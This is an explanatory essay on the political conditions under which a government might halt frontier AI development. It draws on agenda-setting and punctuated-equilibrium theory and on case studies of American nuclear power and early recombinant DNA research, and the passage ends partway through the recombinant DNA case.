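# The political conditions for a government halt on frontier AI development

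## How an issue reaches a government's agenda

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist, or that companies are developing, at a given time. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to stop companies from building anything more capable, either permanently or until someone can show that it is safe. By December 2026, presidents, company heads and legislators were openly debating whether to slow development, but no slowdown had become law. Governments have faced similar choices about other technologies, including nuclear power, genetic engineering and chemical weapons, and made very different decisions. Political scientists' models of agenda setting, the process by which officials come to attend to some issues and not others, help explain why.

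### What counts as a halt

A halt is a government-imposed stop, temporary or permanent, on developing AI systems more capable than existing ones. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt that lasts for a fixed period or until stated conditions are met. A voluntary stop by companies or scientists is not a halt under this definition, although it can come before one.

A halt is easily confused with weaker measures. Suppose a company plans to train a system well beyond any it has built. A transparency rule would make the company publish its safety tests or report them to an agency before going ahead. A licensing rule would make it wait for a regulator's approval. Under a slowdown, which some AI companies call pacing, the government would deliberately limit the speed of development, so the company could still build the system, but later or in smaller steps. Under a halt, the company could not build the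 system while the order lasted.

The boundary between a halt and other regulation is sometimes unclear. A licence that no applicant can obtain is in effect a halt. A moratorium that ends when developers meet a safety standard resembles a licensing rule, except that it stops every developer at once, while a licence covers one system at a time. Still, most real proposals are clearly one or the other, and the distinction matters because campaigners and news reports often present support for one measure as support for another. A person who tells a pollster that AI companies should have to test their systems has not said whether the companies should stop building them. A legislator may even sponsor a licensing bill in the hope of making a halt unnecessary. Counting both as supporters of a halt makes it seem much closer to adoption than it is.

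### Public attention, official discussion and decision

"The agenda" can mean any of three lists. The public agenda contains the issues that the public and the media are paying attention to. The governmental agenda contains the issues that officials and legislators are seriously discussing. The decision agenda is much shorter and contains only the proposals up for a decision, such as a vote, an order or a treaty signature.

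An issue can sit near the top of the public agenda for months without officials taking it up, partly because decision-makers can attend to only a few issues at once. Cairney's (2011) chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* describes a model in which policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly. Cairney observes that decision-makers who focus on one issue have to ignore 99 others. They leave the rest to specialist officials and the interest groups that regularly deal with those officials. These specialists often have reasons to keep outsiders away, and can do so by presenting the issue as technical, dull or largely solved. A minister who hears public alarm may then hear from the department that it is already dealing with the problem.

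Moving from discussion to decision is harder. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) separately examines why governments never adopt some of the policies they put on the agenda. A legislator can hold a hearing without a draft law, a budget or a majority, and an industry that dislikes the idea can wait to oppose it. Once a vote is near, someone has to draft the law and find time for it in the legislative schedule, and opponents who ignored the hearing start lobbying.

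An issue can come close to a government's agenda without reaching it, as electricity prices did in Pennsylvania. The state had capped prices when it opened its electricity market to competition in the 1990s. When the cap expired at one small utility in 2006, its customers' costs rose by roughly 70%. About 85% of the state's consumers still had capped rates, and those caps were due to end in 2010 and 2011. In May 2008 the state's consumer advocate forecast increases of between 8% and 63% at the five companies concerned. Mallinson's *Where Was the Electricity?* describes worried consumers, legislators with several competing bills, and a governor who wanted to act and called for a special session on energy. No policy followed, because the financial crisis of 2008 and then a long fight over the 2009 state budget took over the legislature's agenda, and the pressure to act on electricity prices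 faded.

### Problems, proposals and politics

The most widely used account of these successes and failures is in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Mucciaroni, a later commentator on Kingdon's model, reports that Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policymaking, mainly in health and transport.

Kingdon based his model, now known as multiple streams, on a 1972 argument by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. They argued that people in large organisations often start with an answer, perhaps because it is their speciality or would enlarge their office, and wait for a problem that suits it. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, a page of extracts from Kingdon's book, includes their phrase for this, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". In Kingdon's model, problems,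 proposals and politics each develop largely on their own, like separate streams, and a major change becomes possible when the three come together.

People put up with many bad conditions for years. A condition becomes a problem, in Kingdon's sense, when people in and around government come to believe that the government ought to do something about it. Sometimes this happens because an indicator that officials watch, such as an index of housing affordability, gets worse. It can also follow a focusing event, a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws attention to the problem. Officials also learn about problems from feedback on existing policy, which may be a formal evaluation or just complaints from the staff who run a programme.

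A bad figure or a disaster becomes a political problem only when someone interprets it as one. In *From policy theory to application*, a draft guide for researchers who use the model, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis warn against inferring a problem from bad figures alone. They want evidence from speeches, interviews or memoirs that officials thought they had to act. They also expect politicians to notice a condition sooner if it threatens their re-election. Gerhard Schröder's first government in Germany had promised to bring unemployment down to a specific number, yet it addressed the issue only about half a year before the next election. Much of the harm that supporters of an AI halt want to prevent lies in the future, so there is no death toll to serve as an indicator. Officials who want a number to watch have to rely on proxies such as test results and reports of smaller incidents.

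Proposals develop elsewhere and more slowly, among researchers, civil servants, legislative staff and interest-group analysts. Kingdon compared their world to the "primeval soup" of early biology. Specialists float ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, then redraft them after criticism and combine them with others. This can take years, and most ideas disappear. According to Herweg and her co-authors, the proposals that remain are technically feasible, fit values that specialists and politicians can accept, have a tolerable cost and are likely to find decision-makers receptive. The stream is ready when at least one proposal meets all of these criteria.

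The demand to "stop building more powerful AI" is therefore not yet a proposal in Kingdon's sense. To be feasible, a halt would need a rule that lets an inspector determine which projects it covers, and some way to catch a company that breaks it. To be acceptable, it would need a justification that legislators who generally dislike state control of research could repeat in public. The losses would include income for companies and investors and benefits for users, and many politicians would also count any advantage a rival country gained in the meantime. Specialists can work on all of this before the public takes any interest.

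The politics stream consists of the national mood, organised interests, and turnover in office. Kingdon used "national mood" to mean that a large number of people across the country are thinking along similar lines. Politicians' beliefs about the mood are what matter, and those beliefs can be wrong. Zohlnhöfer found that key figures in Germany's labour-market reforms had misjudged it, in a study that drew mostly on memoirs. Because the mood matters as politicians perceive it, Kingdon warned that it may differ from opinion polls. Politicians now commission and use polls, so Herweg and colleagues think this warning is too strict and accept polling as a reasonable substitute where nothing better exists.

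In Kingdon's account, organised interests rarely set the agenda and mostly block or amend what is already on it. Politicians weigh up which side seems stronger. Turnover among officeholders can change the agenda much faster, because a new president, minister or committee chair may welcome an idea that the previous one would not discuss.

A halt needs less political support to reach a government's agenda than to be adopted. For the agenda stage, Herweg and colleagues require only that one well-placed politician, such as the responsible minister or an influential member of parliament, support the proposal and be willing to assemble a majority for it. Adoption requires the majority itself, so conditions that are good enough to get a halt discussed can be far too weak to get it passed. Kingdon designed the multiple streams model to explain agendas. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by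 DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, recounts how later scholars extended the model to decisions and implementation, but it remains easier to use for explaining why politicians discussed something than why they voted for it.

### How proposals get through a policy window

A policy window is a limited period in which someone can join the three streams and move a proposal forward. It can open on the problem side, when an indicator worsens or a disaster happens and politicians regard it as relevant to them, or on the political side, after an election, a change of minister or a shift in mood. Carter and Jacobs note in *Explaining Radical Policy Change* that the windows in Kingdon's own examples typically closed within a few months, but that the one around the British Climate Change Act stayed open for at least four years.

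A policy window leads to change only if someone uses it. Kingdon gave the central role to policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, money or reputation in joining a proposal to a problem and a political opening. They may be ministers, campaigners, officials or academics, and it helps if they are persistent, well connected, able to get a hearing and good at negotiating. One example from the literature is Ken Livingstone, who as mayor of London promoted a charge for driving into the city centre and tied his own re-election to its success. Persistence may matter most, because windows often close without a change in policy. Zahariadis examined six windows for the privatisation of British Rail between 1974 and 1992, and privatisation came only in 1993.

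Entrepreneurs can join the streams by starting with a problem or with a solution. Carter and Jacobs, using Zahariadis's terms, call the first consequential coupling and the second doctrinal coupling. In consequential coupling, a problem emerges, pressure builds and the government looks for a solution. In doctrinal coupling, the opening comes in politics when a party or leader arrives with a solution already chosen, usually for ideological reasons, and supporters look for a problem that fits it.

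Whether a government starts from a problem or from a commitment to a halt probably affects which measure it adopts. After a serious AI accident, officials would want a remedy for that accident. A halt would have to compete with narrower measures, such as a ban on one use or a compulsory test, which would often be cheaper and more readily available. If a government came to office already committed to a halt, its supporters could present the halt as the answer to whichever problem most persuaded voters, perhaps lost jobs, even if their own motive was fear of something worse. That might win a majority more easily, but the halt would be harder to defend if the chosen problem eased or someone found a simpler way to deal with it.

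A single missing stream can block a proposal. Suppose a battery fire on a ferry kills thirty passengers and leads the news for a week. Nobody doubts that there is a problem. The transport minister faces an election in the spring and is eager to act, the opposition agrees, and the ferry companies are too embarrassed to object. But the minister cannot ban the ferries, because they are the only link to a dozen islands, and no engineer has yet worked out how to test whether a marine battery is safe. The minister sets up an inquiry, which produces a good fire test two years later. By then there is another minister, and the cabinet is busy with a hospital strike. If the test had been ready a year before the fire, the minister could have imposed it within weeks. More public anger would have made no difference, because the minister already wanted to act and lacked only a workable measure.

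### When disasters change policy

A disaster can quickly open a window for policy change, but even a severe AI accident might not produce a halt. The American political scientist Thomas Birkland, who has spent much of his career studying how disasters affect policy, has become more cautious over time about how much they change it.

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or even a politician's personal experience. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) proposes limiting the term to events that happen at a particular place and time. Birkland calls an event a *potential* focusing event if it is rare, harmful, affects a specific community (a locality or a group with a shared interest), and becomes known to the public and elites at the same moment. When everyone learns of an event at once, insiders lose their usual chance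 to agree on an account of what happened before others start arguing about it.

Vivid pictures and sympathetic victims bring news coverage. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill was very influential in the United States partly because broadcasters could show oil-covered wildlife in real time, and partly because it happened in Alaska, which Americans thought of as wilderness. Birkland suspects that the same spill in an industrial harbour would have seemed like more damage to an already damaged place. Advocates use the coverage to present the event as a failure of existing policy and to argue that their own proposal would have prevented it, or at least made it less harmful.

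In earlier work, Birkland suggested that focusing events lead people to learn about the "real" problems behind them. The 2019 paper calls that view "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete. Events may break a deadlock or speed up a change already under way, but they don't guarantee that any policy will change. A large event also becomes a symbol, which people on each side of a dispute can interpret to suit themselves. The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima reopened debates about nuclear power in Japan, the United States and Europe, and different countries drew different conclusions from it.

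To put an issue on the agenda, an event needs what Kingdon called an accompaniment. It matters more when the issue is already on people's minds, when a remedy is ready, and when advocates can get that remedy to decision-makers before attention moves on. If opponents can slow the process, the debate shifts from the horror of the event to the drawbacks of the response.

Some of the harms feared from AI fit Birkland's definition poorly. Gradual job losses have no date and no location. If a cyberattack came to light in stages, and investigators needed months to establish an AI system's role, officials and companies would have time to prepare their accounts. A single visible catastrophe would fit well, but its effect would still depend on other conditions. The concept also risks circularity, because nobody can know how focal an event was until they have seen what followed (Birkland usually looks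 at the next two years). "There was no focusing event" can then become another way of saying that nothing changed.

### What remains after attention fades

Opponents who try to delay action are counting on public attention to fade, a pattern that the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He argued that American public attention to most domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" that has little to do with whether the problems are getting better or worse. At first, some experts are alarmed by a problem but the public is not. Then, often after dramatic events, the public makes an "alarmed discovery" of the problem and is very confident that the country can solve it quickly. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest declines as they grow discouraged, feel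 threatened or get bored. For a long time afterwards, the issue gets attention only now and then.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and to lack lasting excitement. Car owners, for example, benefit from the arrangements that leave poorer people with bad public transport. AI fits this description only partly. Many people benefit from the technology and would quickly see what they lost under a halt. But the people whom a future catastrophe would hurt are not a suffering minority today, and AI keeps producing news, which may hold people's interest for longer than Downs's description suggests.

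A burst of public alarm can have lasting effects, because governments may create agencies and programmes that remain after the alarm has gone. Downs wrote that new institutions "almost always persist", and that the American anti-poverty office of the 1960s still existed, with some successful programmes, after poverty had faded as a national issue.

Peters and Hogwood tested this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. In the environment, two-thirds of the activity fell in the 1970s. For areas that peaked early enough, they also compared activity before and after the peak. Across defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity fell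 after the peak decade but was still on average 66% higher than before it.

The result is suggestive rather than conclusive. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, but Peters and Hogwood's table shows no rise in housing changes: 16 in the 1930s, then 13, 20 and 16 in the three decades after the peak. They also acknowledge that a new organisation is not the same as a new policy, since governments sometimes reorganise without changing what they do. Their more useful contribution may be to ask whether people realise the cost before or after the government acts, which Downs never made clear. The proposal fails if they realise it before, but if they realise it afterwards, opponents have to abolish an agency that already has staff, a budget and often a group of citizens who depend on it.

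This argument is hard to apply to a halt, because a moratorium with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, whereas an agency continues until someone ends it. The expiry date may well fall after public interest has declined and the drawbacks have become clear. Peters and Hogwood's evidence suggests that a permanent regulator with the power to stop development would be more likely to produce lasting restraint than a fixed pause with no institution to support it, although the regulator would be harder to create quickly.

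### How to compare the cases

Nuclear power, recombinant DNA, heritable genome editing, chemical weapons and climate policy all involve attempts to restrain something that governments, companies or scientists wanted to do. The same two questions apply to each of them and to AI: how far did restraint get, and which conditions were present when it advanced or stopped?

| How far restraint got | What would show it |
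|---|---|
| Public agenda | Sustained news coverage; surveys in which people raise the issue |
| Governmental agenda | Hearings, official inquiries, ministers' speeches, draft bills |
| Decision agenda | A scheduled vote, an order awaiting signature, a treaty text open for signature |
| Adoption | An enacted law, a signed order, a ratified treaty |
| Lasting force | Authorities still enforce the measure, and people still obey it, after attention has moved on |

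The conditions come from Kingdon's model: a problem that officials recognised, a proposal that specialists considered workable, favourable politics, a policy window, and someone able to use it. The timing of each condition also matters, because a proposal finished two years after the window closed counts as missing, as it did for the ferries.

This sort of comparison is easy to do badly, because with loose definitions a writer can always find three ready streams behind a law that passed and a missing one behind a law that failed. DeLeo and his co-authors, who counted 334 journal articles that applied the multiple streams model between 2014 and 2022, repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers share the model's vocabulary but not its definitions. Paul Sabatier, another scholar of the policy process, criticised the model in 2007 as difficult to falsify, and Herweg and colleagues accept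 that its concepts still need firmer definitions. They recommend that researchers also study windows that opened and led to nothing, as Mallinson did in Pennsylvania, although historians tend to notice a window because somebody used it. It also helps to judge each condition from what people said and wrote before they knew the outcome.

The choice of cases is a further weakness. They are few, well known, and different from one another in many ways at once. They leave out any proposal to restrain a technology that failed in a subcommittee and was never covered by the press or studied by historians. The well-known cases therefore almost certainly exaggerate how often attempts at restraint make progress, and they are a poor basis for estimating a probability. They are more useful for testing sweeping claims. A single lasting restriction adopted without a disaster would show that a disaster is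 not strictly necessary, and a single disaster that led to no restriction would show that a disaster is not enough.

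## American nuclear power: how a settled policy came apart

In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later much of the public thought it was dangerous, and electricity companies were giving up on new reactors. Congress never imposed a national halt, but the settled policy of promoting reactors collapsed. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used this reversal as a leading example of punctuated equilibrium, their model in which policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly.

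### A small group in control

Very few people decided American nuclear policy after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stressed weapons and secrecy and ruled out private commercial use. A five-member Atomic Energy Commission ran what a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors today, calls "a virtual Government monopoly". When Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, it told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. Another Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, covering events to about 1971, finds that the Atomic Energy Commission gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion, and much less to regulation.

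The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission in Congress, shared its enthusiasm. The committee drew members from both houses and dealt with nearly everything nuclear, including the commission's budget, international agreements, health effects and waste. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a guide to the published hearings, credits it with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy. Legislators who worried about reactor safety had to raise their concerns with a committee that wanted more reactors built.

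Baumgartner and Jones call such an arrangement a policy monopoly. It combines institutions that control who takes part in decisions with a supporting idea that outsiders find hard to argue against. This idea, called the policy image, is how people commonly understand an issue, and it mixes facts with emotional appeals. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), an image that protects a monopoly usually appeals to core political values and is simple enough to explain to anybody.

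Nuclear power's image was one of progress. The historian Mario Del Pero borrows the term "progress package" from the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who used it for the framing of nuclear power as a matter of society's commitment to technology and growth. People who accepted this framing would tend to see a faulty valve as a job for engineers and an opponent of the plant as an opponent of progress. Jones and Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that specialists in a monopoly also filter out evidence that does not fit the image, citing civilian nuclear power as an example.

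The rest of the government left these specialists alone because its attention was limited. While an issue stays with its specialists, policy changes in small steps. Complaints win minor concessions, and insiders can dismiss anyone who wants more as uninformed or irresponsible. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) calls this negative feedback and compares it to a thermostat, which responds to falling temperatures with more heat. Similarly, a push away from the existing policy produces a push back towards it.

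### How critics found other venues

A venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as a court, an agency or a committee. Critics who lose in one venue can try another, a tactic known as venue shopping. Nuclear power was unusually exposed to this tactic because every reactor needed a site and a licence, and local opponents could contest each application. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how opponents of the Diablo Canyon plant in California and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire learned enough engineering to diagnose each plant's faults and enough regulatory law to make use of them. This made it harder for officials and the industry to dismiss them as people who did not understand reactors.

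Opponents of nuclear plants also turned to the courts. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission was not meeting its duties under a new environmental law. Judges who had no part in promoting reactors were now telling the commission what it had to consider before licensing one.

Other legislators also wanted a say. In July 1974 Senator Symington introduced a bill to guarantee the Senate the nuclear information it needed to make decisions, and a companion bill in the House would have made the Joint Committee report to both chambers. The Joint Committee unanimously approved its own version two weeks later, and the commission did not object, according to papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Congress went further later that year, voting to abolish the commission and give its regulatory work to the new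 Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee, and several ordinary committees took over its jurisdiction.

States could also halt construction within their own borders. Wisconsin banned new nuclear plants, and the ban lasted long after nuclear power had stopped being front-page news. The state repealed it only in 2016, when few people were paying attention and the press gave opponents of the repeal almost no coverage.

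Each successful challenge made the next one easier, a process Baumgartner and Jones call positive feedback. In their account, nuclear power's worsening image gave agencies and politicians who had stayed out of the issue a reason to get involved. Their criticism damaged the image further, which drew in more of them.

A settled policy can change without anyone's values changing. An official who has always believed that reactors are modern, good for growth and somewhat dangerous may support them in 1960, when thinking mainly about growth, and oppose them in 1975, when thinking mainly about danger. People also watch one another. A legislator with little time has no reason to work on an issue that is making no progress, but may join in once others seem likely to, so expecting change can help bring it about.

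In a 1991 article, Baumgartner and Jones called this outcome "subsystem collapse" (quoted on the page *Subsystem collapse*). They define it as organisational changes that let interests unsupportive of an industry intrude on policy "in critical ways", and accept that it can vary in degree. New institutions can then make the change last, as Downs also argued.

Moving to a wider venue does not always help the challengers. Baumgartner and colleagues cite Virginie Guiraudon, who studied immigration policy in France, Germany and the Netherlands and found that a group that loses in a narrow venue may lose more heavily in a broad one. When immigrants' rights organisations won in national courts, their opponents took the issue to the European Union and weakened those victories.

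### The decline before Three Mile Island

The dates do not support the claim, made in many accounts, that American nuclear power failed when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979.

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their best-known book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) describe a study of eight issues across the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They coded entries in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles, along with *New York Times* coverage, congressional records and regulatory data. The media coding measured how much attention each issue received and which image of it dominated. They then compared the long-run trends, without elaborate statistics, to see whether an issue's image changed before policy did. They found that attention tends to settle on one image at a time. By their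 dating, nuclear power's image had reversed by 1975, several years before the Three Mile Island accident.

Polls point the same way as the media coding, which measures what editors printed and not necessarily what readers thought. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that people in an October 1978 Louis Harris poll opposed having a nuclear plant in their community by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal of Harris's earlier results. CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident and found virtually no change.

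Orders for new reactors also collapsed early. They peaked at 41 in 1973, then dropped to two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. So about 95% of the fall came before the year of the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) report in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 also came before the accident.

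Hearings are weaker evidence on timing. Lichter observed in 1983, in *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, that congressional and regulatory hearings had multiplied and become more critical. That fits the model, but the accident had happened four years earlier, so the observation cannot show whether the hearings changed before or after it. Lichter also warned against assuming that the decision-makers had become as wary of nuclear plants as the public was.

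The accident still mattered. Regulators wrote more rules and enforced them more strictly afterwards, and 60% of the cancellations came after it. Five companies soon dropped plans for nine plants. Some of those projects might have been cancelled anyway, but nobody can say how many.

A competing explanation for the decline is economic. Hultman and Koomey stress that the industry already had serious problems with cost and competition. The average time to build a plant rose from about seven years in 1970 to twelve by the end of the decade, which meant more years of interest payments before the plant sold any electricity. Presidential support did not solve these problems. After the 1973 oil crisis, the Nixon administration's energy plan called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, just as orders began to collapse.

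The political and economic explanations are hard to separate. *Time* blamed safety and environmental concerns for the longer building times. When critics won stricter conditions, plants took longer to build and cost more, which made the promise of electricity "too cheap to meter" sound absurd. Even so, the industry was already commercially weak. The critics might have achieved much less against a profitable, growing industry, which is what supporters of an AI halt would face.

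The case counts against the idea that restraint has to wait for a disaster. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, opponents of nuclear power had spent years learning the engineering, bringing lawsuits and finding officials who would listen. If they had started that work on the day of the accident, the public's alarm might well have faded before they were ready to use it.

### Why change comes in jumps

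Baumgartner and Jones later extended the model from particular issues to government in general. Their explanation relies on friction, meaning the obstacles to turning information into a decision. Friction is partly mental, since officials have to notice a problem, interpret it and think of a response, and partly institutional, since a bill, for example, has to get through committees, two chambers and sometimes a supermajority vote. Little happens while the pressure for change is weaker than this friction. When the pressure becomes stronger, the government has to deal with years of neglected problems at once.

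Suppose new evidence against a policy arrives every year, with a strength of 1, 2 or 3 points, and the legislature acts only when the total reaches 10. It then changes the policy by the full total, and the count resets to zero.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pressure | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Accumulated pressure | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
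| Policy change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence in year 6 was no stronger than in year 2 or year 9, when policy did not change. A journalist who looked only at year 6 would probably credit that year's events with the whole reform. In real politics, positive feedback can make the jump even larger, because newcomers bring their own demands.

Kurtosis is a measure of how far a set of changes follows this pattern. If $x_i$ is the change in year $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average change and $n$ is the number of years, then

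$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power gives rare, extreme years great weight. In the example, the yearly pressure has a kurtosis of about 1.7 and the policy changes about 8.1, compared with 3 for a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Ten years are far too few for a serious estimate, but the example shows how friction turns steady pressure into very uneven policy.

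Real budgets show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the yearly percentage change, after inflation, in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. There were more tiny changes, fewer moderate changes and many more very large changes than in the rough bell curve that would be expected if officials had adjusted smoothly to many independent pressures. Changes were tiny where attention was elsewhere and officials started from last year's budget. Moderate changes were scarce because pressure too weak to overcome friction rarely has much effect. Some of the very large changes were increases of more than 160%.

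If friction causes the jumps, they should be more extreme at the stages of policymaking where it is harder to act. *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, by Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, reports that a 2003 study by Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen tested this on 15 American data sets, ranging from election results and stock-market returns to hearings, laws and budgets. Abrupt changes appeared in all of them, and they were more severe where collective action was harder. A rising number of hearings may therefore be a poor guide to how close supporters of a halt are to getting a law.

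The budget pattern alone does not prove scarce attention causes the jumps. A mixture of calm and volatile programmes would also produce a sharp peak and fat tails, even if each programme's changes followed its own bell curve. The comparison across stages is better evidence because it tests a prediction specific to friction.

### Objections and replies

The model is much better at explaining jumps in policy than at predicting them. Baumgartner and his co-authors concede that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They defend it as a theory of the whole system, much as a seismologist can estimate how often large earthquakes occur without knowing when the next will come. That defence is reasonable for a scholar, but the model is little help to a campaigner or a company that wants to know whether policy will change next year.

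In *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (2015), Hegelich, Fraune and Knollmann used data mining to link decisive changes in the American nuclear budget to attention from Congress and the president. This makes the theory more precise about a single policy. But a forecaster would still have to know when that attention would shift, and Beyer and colleagues find the literature "still somewhat vague" on what causes such shifts.

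Scholars can also disagree about whether a jump has occurred. *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (Shockley, 2017) reviews three articles from the same journal issue on the 1998 settlement between 46 American states and the tobacco industry. David Givel argued that the change was only symbolic because state policy still mostly favoured the industry. Robert Wood and Jeff Worsham both considered it a real punctuation, and Worsham traced the build-up back to 1964. Because specialists can disagree about an event of this size, supporters of the model have some freedom to choose the cases that fit.

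Shockley objects that the model describes how policies change without explaining why. Baumgartner and Jones mention policy entrepreneurs, but Shockley thinks the model would work almost as well without them, and proposes to give them a causal role taken from economics. Joseph Schumpeter held that entrepreneurs disturb a stable market by introducing something new, while Israel Kirzner held that they move the market back towards balance by acting on opportunities that others have missed. In politics, entrepreneurs could help to break up a policy monopoly and then help to settle whatever replaces it.

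In Baumgartner and Jones's account, individual entrepreneurs try to change how other people understand an issue, and they choose fights partly by estimating who else will join. Shockley accepts that these mechanisms have causal implications but thinks they explain shifts in attention better than the content of the resulting policy. The criticism seems fair for tobacco, since Baumgartner and Jones credit most of the action to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. It is less damaging for nuclear power, where many local groups, judges and officials contributed and no single person was indispensable.

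The hardest cases for the model are shocks that had different effects in different countries. Grossman's *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power Policies in Europe* uses opinion polls and policy histories to compare Sweden, France and West Germany after the 1973–74 oil shock, Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The oil shock affected all three countries but pushed France hardest towards nuclear power, under the slogan "No oil, no gas, no coal, no choice". Three Mile Island had little effect on policy in France or West Germany, but in Sweden it led to a referendum and a plan to phase out nuclear power. Chernobyl almost completely reversed German public opinion and led to a policy of ending the country's nuclear programme, while French policy remained in place.

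Grossman attributes the differences to institutions and culture. A strong French presidency could ignore a temporary change in public opinion. In West Germany, small parties in state parliaments and campaign groups could keep the issue on the political agenda after most people had moved on. Swedes, in Grossman's account, were less willing to let experts decide which dangers were acceptable. Grossman therefore calls the model "useful but incomplete", because a shock only creates an opportunity.

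Defenders of punctuated equilibrium theory accept part of this criticism. Baumgartner and his co-authors say that institutions affect both the route and the size of a policy change, and they warn that differences caused by the timing of campaigns can be mistaken for the effects of institutions. They also have evidence that the general pattern holds across countries. Beyer and colleagues cite a 2009 comparison of the United States, Belgium and Denmark, in which greater friction went with more abrupt change in every country. But that finding concerns how unevenly governments act, and Grossman's question is about the direction of policy change. Some researchers now add a second theory to answer it. *Cascading Failures, Course Reversals, and Closures*, an April 2026 conference paper on German nuclear policy after Chernobyl and Fukushima, combines punctuated equilibrium with the advocacy coalition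 framework, which explains policy through long-running contests between alliances with different beliefs.

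## Recombinant DNA: a voluntary pause that became federal guidelines

Critics of nuclear power had to fight an established industry, but the first people to call for limits on recombinant DNA were the scientists about to use it. In 1974 the technique had not made anyone rich or hurt anyone. For seven months, scientists around the world put off the experiments that worried them most. The US government then turned their ideas about safety into conditions for research grants. Congress considered making those conditions binding on everyone but never did.

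### An experiment with a tumour virus

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They cut out a gene with enzymes, attach it to a carrier such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria) and put both into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the new gene whenever it divides, and may also make the protein the gene codes for. Drug companies now make insulin this way.

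The experiments usually used *Escherichia coli*. Some strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a laboratory worker swallowed a few cells carrying a gene for a toxin, the gene might spread to bacteria in other people. Nobody knew how likely this was. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned that accidents in this field, unlike car accidents, "are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 2025).

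The dispute began when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan on a summer course, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation "a pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz became uneasy and dropped the experiment.

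The question became more pressing in 1973, when John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put frog DNA into *E. coli* and the bacteria copied it. Scientists at that year's Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and *Science* published their request. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had recognised a problem without any disaster, after an experiment worked and several groups planned to go further.

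### What the scientists paused

Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974 to discuss what to do. The result, known as the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In the letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

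- giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strains did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance genes that did not exist in nature;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

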